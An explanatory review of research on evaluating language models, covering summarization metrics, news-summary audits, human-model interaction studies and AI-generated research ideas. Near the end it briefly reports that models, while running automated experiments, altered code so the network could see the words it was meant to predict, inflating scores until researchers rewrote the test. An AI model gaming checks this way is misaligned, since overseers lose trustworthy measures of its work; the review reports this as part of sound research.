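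"On par" therefore describes averages. The result is good evidence that neither side had a large advantage that most readers would recognize. It doesn't show that the two summaries of any given article were equally good, or that the model would have matched experienced journalists. An overall preference can also hide differences in rare errors. In a separate check, crowd workers judged 93% of the writers' summaries faithful, compared with 98% of the model's in the earlier round, but that round used a different prompt and more articles.

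Zhang and colleagues concluded that such evaluations may have reached the limit of what they can show about summaries of single news articles. As with HUSE, the tests need more data as models improve, and a human reference is no longer the best possible answer. The researchers recommend testing summaries in a practical use, where the reader's needs are clearer. HALIE, a 2022 Stanford study that Hashimoto did not coauthor, had already tried something similar by having people edit a model's summaries.

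### Do metrics without references avoid the problem?

A metric could avoid bad references by comparing the summary with the article alone. A year earlier, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) had tested two such metrics that score faithfulness, in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. FactCC is a language model trained on automatically altered sentences to predict whether an article supports a summary. DAE makes a similar prediction for each grammatical link between words, such as the link between a verb and its subject.

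Both metrics had seemed promising because their scores correlated with human ratings, but density, the average length of the passages a summary copies from the article, also correlated with those ratings. Copied text is usually accurate, so density tracks faithfulness across a mixed collection of summaries. Durmus and colleagues call density a spurious correlate because it can't distinguish a true summary from a false one that copies just as much.

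Density correlated with human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC did. Both FactCC and DAE correlated more strongly with density than with human ratings. FactCC had a correlation of 0.59 with density and 0.36 with human ratings, while DAE had 0.76 and 0.38.

Durmus and colleagues next tested whether the metrics could identify the more faithful of two summarization systems. They used human ratings of 16 systems on CNN/DM and separately examined those that were faithful without copying much, which included the best systems of the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each metric ranked as people did.

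| Metric | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| New metric trained to ignore density | 85.3 | 59.2 |

Among the better systems, the existing metrics did worse than chance. For the new metric, Durmus and colleagues trained a model like FactCC together with a second predictor, which predicted the summary's density from the first model's internal representation. They reversed the second predictor's training signal, so the first model learned to discard information about copying. This raised the score to 59.2%, which is still not much better than chance.

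On one conversation dataset, a simple combination of perplexity and length also matched human ratings better than any of the learned metrics, even though neither measure depends on what the other speaker said and so neither can show whether a reply makes sense.

These findings apply to the comparison with freelance writers because the writers and the tuned GPT-3 both copied little enough to fall below the density limit for the group in which the metrics failed. A metric that still rewarded copying would favor the model, which copied more than the writers did.

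*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) argues more generally that any metric that scores text without a reference is itself a generation model, because it can generate text by searching for the output with the highest score. Such a metric tends to give higher scores to text from similar models and may give lower scores to better text written by people. The paper recommends using these metrics to understand a model's behavior, not to measure progress.

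Newer evaluation methods have not removed the need for human checks. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that scores from reference-free methods had a correlation of up to 0.67 with human judgments of short highlights drawn from hotel descriptions and reviews. Language models used as judges marked too many or too few errors, depending on the model.

### How accurate are AI news summaries now?

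Recent tests of AI and news give very different error rates, mainly because their tasks differ. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reports significant problems in 45% of answers. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collected in May and June 2025. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

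In this study the assistants answered questions such as "Who is the Pope?" and had to find their own sources. Several named Pope Francis, who had died the month before, and Copilot did so while giving the date of his death. A system that summarizes one supplied article doesn't have to find the latest news or decide which outlet to trust. Some of the errors, such as misquotation, could occur in either task. Of the answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations' wording or attribution.

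The 45% figure is also more than a year old. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since a first round six months earlier. Some caution is due because the broadcasters have a stake in the result, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work.

In a different task, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots and the AI summaries above search results about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the summaries did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*).

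The closest recent match to the benchmark's task is an audit of web browsers that summarize the page a user is reading. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), Xia, Batorski and colleagues collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. A language model split each summary into sentences and checked them against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, and Chrome the lowest, at 76.6%.

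The audit rated individual sentences, while the benchmark's workers gave each short summary a single yes or no, so the audit's apparently worse results can't be compared directly with the 97% to 99% faithfulness of the best model in 2022. The summaries that Xia and colleagues checked by hand averaged nearly ten sentences. At the audit's overall rates, a summary of that length would contain about 1.7 unsupported sentences, and about one sentence in every four summaries would be contradicted. Many of these summaries would fail under a strict yes-or-no grade. However, the hand check found that the unsupported sentences were rarely invented and mostly came from loose wording or added background, which crowd workers may well accept.

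Xia and colleagues conclude that AI summaries are more accurate than earlier manual audits had suggested. But those audits asked chatbots questions about the news, which is harder than summarizing it, so the difference in task may explain much of the improvement.

### Do people still write better summaries?

None of these audits compared AI summaries with human ones. The Norwegian media group Schibsted did so for 51 news articles, each summarized by a professional journalist, GPT-4 and a Norwegian instruction-tuned model. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Norwegian model had the highest average score, ahead of the journalists. This result agrees with the 2022 benchmark, and the use of professional journalists addresses the concern about the experience of that benchmark's writers. But the test was small and preliminary, and the model's own developers reported it.

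*Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) found that language models' summaries often focus on different events than human writers' summaries do, and took this as a sign that models struggle to find the main story. That conclusion follows only if two human writers would usually choose the same events.

Crowd workers still clearly preferred human summaries on harder material. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models on Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union laws. Crowd workers ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness, but found those of GPT and Claude more coherent. When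 Liu and colleagues repeated the test with newly written human summaries, which no model could have seen in training, the human advantage in faithfulness and informativeness grew.

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies found models competitive because raters gave a single overall preference, which lets fluent writing make up for missing information. Their results only partly support this. Their workers also graded the separate qualities, but the 66% to 90% figures come from overall rankings too. The harder sources probably explain more of the difference, since a model has more to leave out of a novel than out of a news story.

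They also object to counting every statement missing from the source as an error, because human writers often add correct background. On the science summaries, where the instructions invited explanations of technical terms, human writers scored below the average model when only the source counted as evidence, but their scores recovered once the check included outside knowledge. The low grades for XSUM references, like those for human headlines in Kang and Hashimoto's test, may therefore partly reflect true statements that the articles didn't contain.

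Specialists can also disagree with each other about which summary is best. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), headache doctors compared expert summaries of medical research with summaries by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The expert summaries scored slightly higher overall, though not on every criterion. They were the first choice in 52% of responses, about twice the 25% expected by chance with four summaries. One doctor recognized the human summary but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

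## Do scores on finished text predict how well people work with a model?

Mina Lee and 17 co-authors wrote HALIE, the study in which people edited a model's summaries. Tatsunori Hashimoto is not one of them, and his links to the study are indirect. He has written other papers with several of HALIE's authors, including Percy Liang, Esin Durmus and Faisal Ladhak. He and many of HALIE's authors, including Lee, also contributed to a 2021 report about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many AI products. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models supported HALIE. HALIE also cites HUSE on the trade-off between diversity and quality.

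In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that the model with the best scores on finished text is not always the one people work with best.

### How HALIE records a session

People don't use a bare language model. They use a system, which Lee and colleagues divide into the model, the interface on the screen, and the logic that turns the user's input into a prompt. At any moment the system is in a state, which is mostly the text on the screen. The user then takes an action, such as typing a letter or clicking a button. If the action calls for the model, the system builds a prompt from the state, sends it to the model and displays the reply, which creates a new state. The interaction trace is the whole sequence of states and actions:

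[(s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …]

The prompt logic can change what a user gets from the same model. In the crossword task, the screen showed the whole chat, but the system sent the model only the latest message. When a user replied "Are you sure?", the model had no record of its own answer.

Lee and colleagues sort metrics along three axes. A metric can cover the process or only the output. It can reflect the user's perspective (first-person) or an outside one (third-party), which includes automatic counts. It can also measure quality or preference, which differ because a reader may think a story is good without liking it.

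| Target | Perspective | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | User | Preference | Enjoyment of solving a crossword with the model |
| Process | User | Quality | How helpful the model was |
| Process | Third party | Preference | Number of queries during a crossword |
| Process | Third party | Quality | Number of queries per quiz question |
| Output | User | Preference | Satisfaction with the metaphors written |
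| Output | User | Quality | Fluency of the model's answers |
| Output | Third party | Preference | How interesting a metaphor is |
| Output | Third party | Quality | Accuracy of the answers |

Ordinary benchmarks use only the last row. The number of queries appears twice because its meaning depends on the task. In a quiz, many queries suggest wasted effort, but in a crossword they may mean the user enjoys playing with the model.

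The study collected 1,015 traces from crowd workers on five tasks: chatting about social situations, answering multiple-choice questions, solving crosswords, editing summaries and writing metaphors. It compared four models. TextDavinci and TextBabbage were large and small versions of GPT-3 with instruction tuning. Davinci was the large GPT-3 without it, and Jumbo was an untuned model from AI21 Labs.

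### Quizzes and crosswords

For question answering, 342 workers took ten-question quizzes drawn from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and had a model's help on half of the questions. On nutrition, TextBabbage was the least accurate model alone, but it tied with TextDavinci as the best assistant. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the most accurate alone and Jumbo the least, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues speculate that users may have wanted relevant information from the model more than a direct answer.

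These reversals are weak evidence because each subject had only six questions, so one more correct answer raised a model's solo score by 17 percentage points. The reversals were also a minority of the results. Over all 30 questions, people who used TextDavinci answered 69% correctly, compared with 48% to 54% for the other models, and they needed the fewest queries.

The traces show more about how people adapted. An untuned model such as Davinci continues whatever text it receives, so one user learned to type "cancer is caused by" instead of asking what causes cancer. TextBabbage's users increasingly included the answer choices in their prompts. A benchmark that gives every model the same fixed prompt doesn't capture this adjustment.

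In the crossword task, 350 workers each attempted one of five puzzles with help from one of the models. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful, at 3.14 out of 5, while the other models scored between 1.92 and 2.27. But TextDavinci's users filled in significantly more letters correctly on only one of the five puzzles. On another, a *New York Times* crossword, people did worse with both of the tuned models. Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident mistakes seemed helpful. For example, when one player asked who won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage answered "The United States".

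Nobody in this task worked without a model, so the results can't show whether TextDavinci was better than no help. They also don't show that it was useless on the other four puzzles. The 350 workers were spread over 20 combinations of puzzle and model, or about 17 people each, and a real benefit could easily go undetected in groups that small. Across all the puzzles, TextDavinci's users got 63% of letters right, significantly more than the 47% for TextBabbage's users. The *New York Times* puzzle result is harder to dismiss, because on that puzzle the people using the model found most helpful produced significantly worse solutions.

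### Editing summaries

For summarization, 39 workers edited one-sentence summaries of XSUM articles until they were satisfied. Raters who had not used the models judged the unedited summaries of 100 articles.

| Model | Judged faithful by outside raters | Average length before and after editing (words) | Words edited | Helpfulness to users (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 65% | 17.7 → 25.1 | 12.4 | 4.20 |
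| TextBabbage | 89% | 20.1 → 32.6 | 16.3 | 3.40 |
| Davinci | 57% | 17.0 → 25.1 | 14.2 | 3.80 |
| Jumbo | 56% | 14.8 → 25.3 | 15.1 | 3.30 |

The raters found TextBabbage's summaries by far the most faithful, but users edited them the most and preferred to start from TextDavinci's. TextBabbage probably rated so highly because it copied long passages from the article, averaging 16.1 words compared with 4.2 for TextDavinci.

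The lengths in the table help reconcile the two results. Users lengthened TextBabbage's summaries by 12.5 words on average, so they deleted or replaced at most 3.8 of the 16.3 words they edited. For TextDavinci, the same limit is 5.0 words. Most of the extra work on TextBabbage's summaries therefore went into adding words, which suggests users found them accurate but incomplete.

The task also measured how much people's editing changed over a session, which a score for a single output cannot do. After each article, the system added the user's edited summary to the prompt as an example for the next one. Over ten articles, people edited TextDavinci's summaries less and less, but edited TextBabbage's more. Lee and colleagues infer that TextDavinci was better at picking up a user's preferences from examples.

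The two remaining tasks provide less evidence. In the social conversations, TextDavinci led on most ratings, but users were just as willing to keep talking to Davinci, whose replies were more specific to what they had said. When Lee and colleagues sampled five replies to "I have a cat", TextDavinci asked for the cat's name every time. In the metaphor task, users were most satisfied with TextDavinci, while outside raters preferred the sentences that people wrote with Davinci. With only 32 workers, neither difference was statistically significant.

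All four models are now old. Lee and colleagues expected later models to narrow the gap between solo and interactive performance, because developers had begun to tune them for chat. Stanford CRFM, the center that supported the study, reported in a 2023 blog post that ChatGPT and Llama 2 still made several of the same mistakes. The post used selected examples, so it doesn't show how often newer models mislead users.

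### The same questions with and without a person

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) later tested the question-answering result with many more questions, using 396 from MMLU on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The study measured how well people answered alone, how well two models answered alone, and how well people answered after chatting with one of the models. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The public dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

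The size of the gap depended on how Chang and colleagues tested the model alone. When the model had to answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, its scores differed from the accuracy of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points. When they let it answer in its own words and then extracted its choice, the difference fell to 10 points, so a better-designed static test can remove about half of the error.

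Even with the better test, the benchmark overstated how much people would gain from choosing GPT-4o over Llama. GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 points when the models worked alone. It still led when people used the models, but by only 9 points if they used them from the start and 5 points if they first tried each question themselves.

GPT-4o's lead shrank because users affected the two models' accuracy differently. With a user, GPT-4o's accuracy was lower than on its own for 57% of questions and higher for 15%. Llama's was lower for 39% and higher for 44%. Llama made more mistakes for users to catch, and a poorly worded question could reduce GPT-4o's accuracy more because it was higher to begin with.

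Users' poor wording appears to have been the main problem. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. The correct answer appeared in only 36% of these conversations, so most of the errors were not cases of users ignoring good advice. In the rest, the model gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related question or left out information needed to solve the problem. Across the study, only 34% of conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, in which the user enters the question almost word for word, gets an answer and submits it.

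The models could still be helpful. After trying a question alone, people who then used a model corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

The solo score also poorly predicted which questions people would struggle with when using the model. Across questions, its correlation with their accuracy was about 0.45. If users had made no difference, the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94, falling short of 1 only because of sampling error.

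Since studies with people are expensive, Chang and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate the user. Without training for the role, it made too few of the mistakes people make. On new questions, its results with GPT-4o as the assistant correlated at 0.41 with those of real users, lower than the 0.49 for testing the model alone. Training the simulated user on real conversations raised the correlation to 0.63. A simulated user may therefore reduce the number of people a study needs, but researchers must first collect real conversations to train it.

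*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) found a similar result with assistants that look up documents before answering. A model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion when the models worked alone, but the gap closed when people used them. Users still considered the larger model more reliable, so, as in the crossword task, their impressions of the models differed more than their results did.

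GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b are well behind the best current models, so the exact figures will have changed. A stronger model makes fewer errors for users to catch. But it still can't solve a problem if the user has left out a crucial number, unless it responds with a request for it.

### What happened when researchers carried out AI ideas

Hashimoto's own evidence on this question comes from research proposals, which are easy to rate as text but only useful if the research works. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each propose a new way of prompting language models. An AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of the same seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, and the agent ranked them. A language model then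 rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style so that reviewers couldn't recognize the AI's by the writing.

The 79 expert reviewers did not know the source of each idea. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated the AI ideas significantly higher for novelty, with an average of 5.64 compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, did not differ significantly.

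Caution is warranted because the human writers said their submissions were only about average compared with their own past ideas, and because the reviewers agreed with each other little more than chance would predict. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and compared which ideas each half rated best and worst, the halves agreed 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same test on papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, gave 72%.

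Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed up by having 43 researchers carry out one idea each. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from among them, without learning its source. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed, also without knowing the ideas' sources.

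| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores fell significantly more and ended up lower on all of them. The human ideas' final lead was not statistically significant, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but not that they were worse.

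Chance may explain part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas in this study started with an average of 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while all the AI ideas in the earlier study averaged about 5.5. Reviewers had probably overrated this group, so its scores would have tended to fall on a second review anyway. That could account for only about half a point of the 1.9-point drop in effectiveness.

The written reviews suggest a better explanation, which is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Reviewers of the papers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some of the AI proposals had gained credit for impractical plans. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer singled out this plan as a possible major contribution. The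 researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded them.

For individual ideas, the early scores barely predicted the later ones. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas in each group, the true correlation could still be moderately positive. Ratings also can't predict much when experts barely agree on them, so the low correlations may be due as much to disagreement among reviewers as to the ideas themselves.

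### Using experiments as the score

Having people spend 100 hours on each idea is too slow for routine testing. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Hashimoto, had AI do this work instead. A language model proposed ideas for improving the training of other models, and the system turned each idea into code, ran the experiment and reported the result. The model then used the results to propose better ideas. With Claude 4.5 models, more than 90% of the ideas for one of the two tasks ran successfully.

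One task was to train a small model to solve math problems. Within ten rounds, the search raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, about the same as the best student in a Stanford graduate course (68.8%). The other task was to train a small language model faster. The search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

Models can inflate measured results less easily than they can impress a reviewer, but they can still do it. During early development, models several times changed the code so that the network had access to the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to rewrite the test to prevent this.

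They also used the results to train Qwen3-30B, the open model that had proposed the ideas. Its ideas improved on average, but its best idea did not, because the model converged on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. Similarly, lowering the temperature in the HUSE experiments had made headlines less diverse while improving their ratings.
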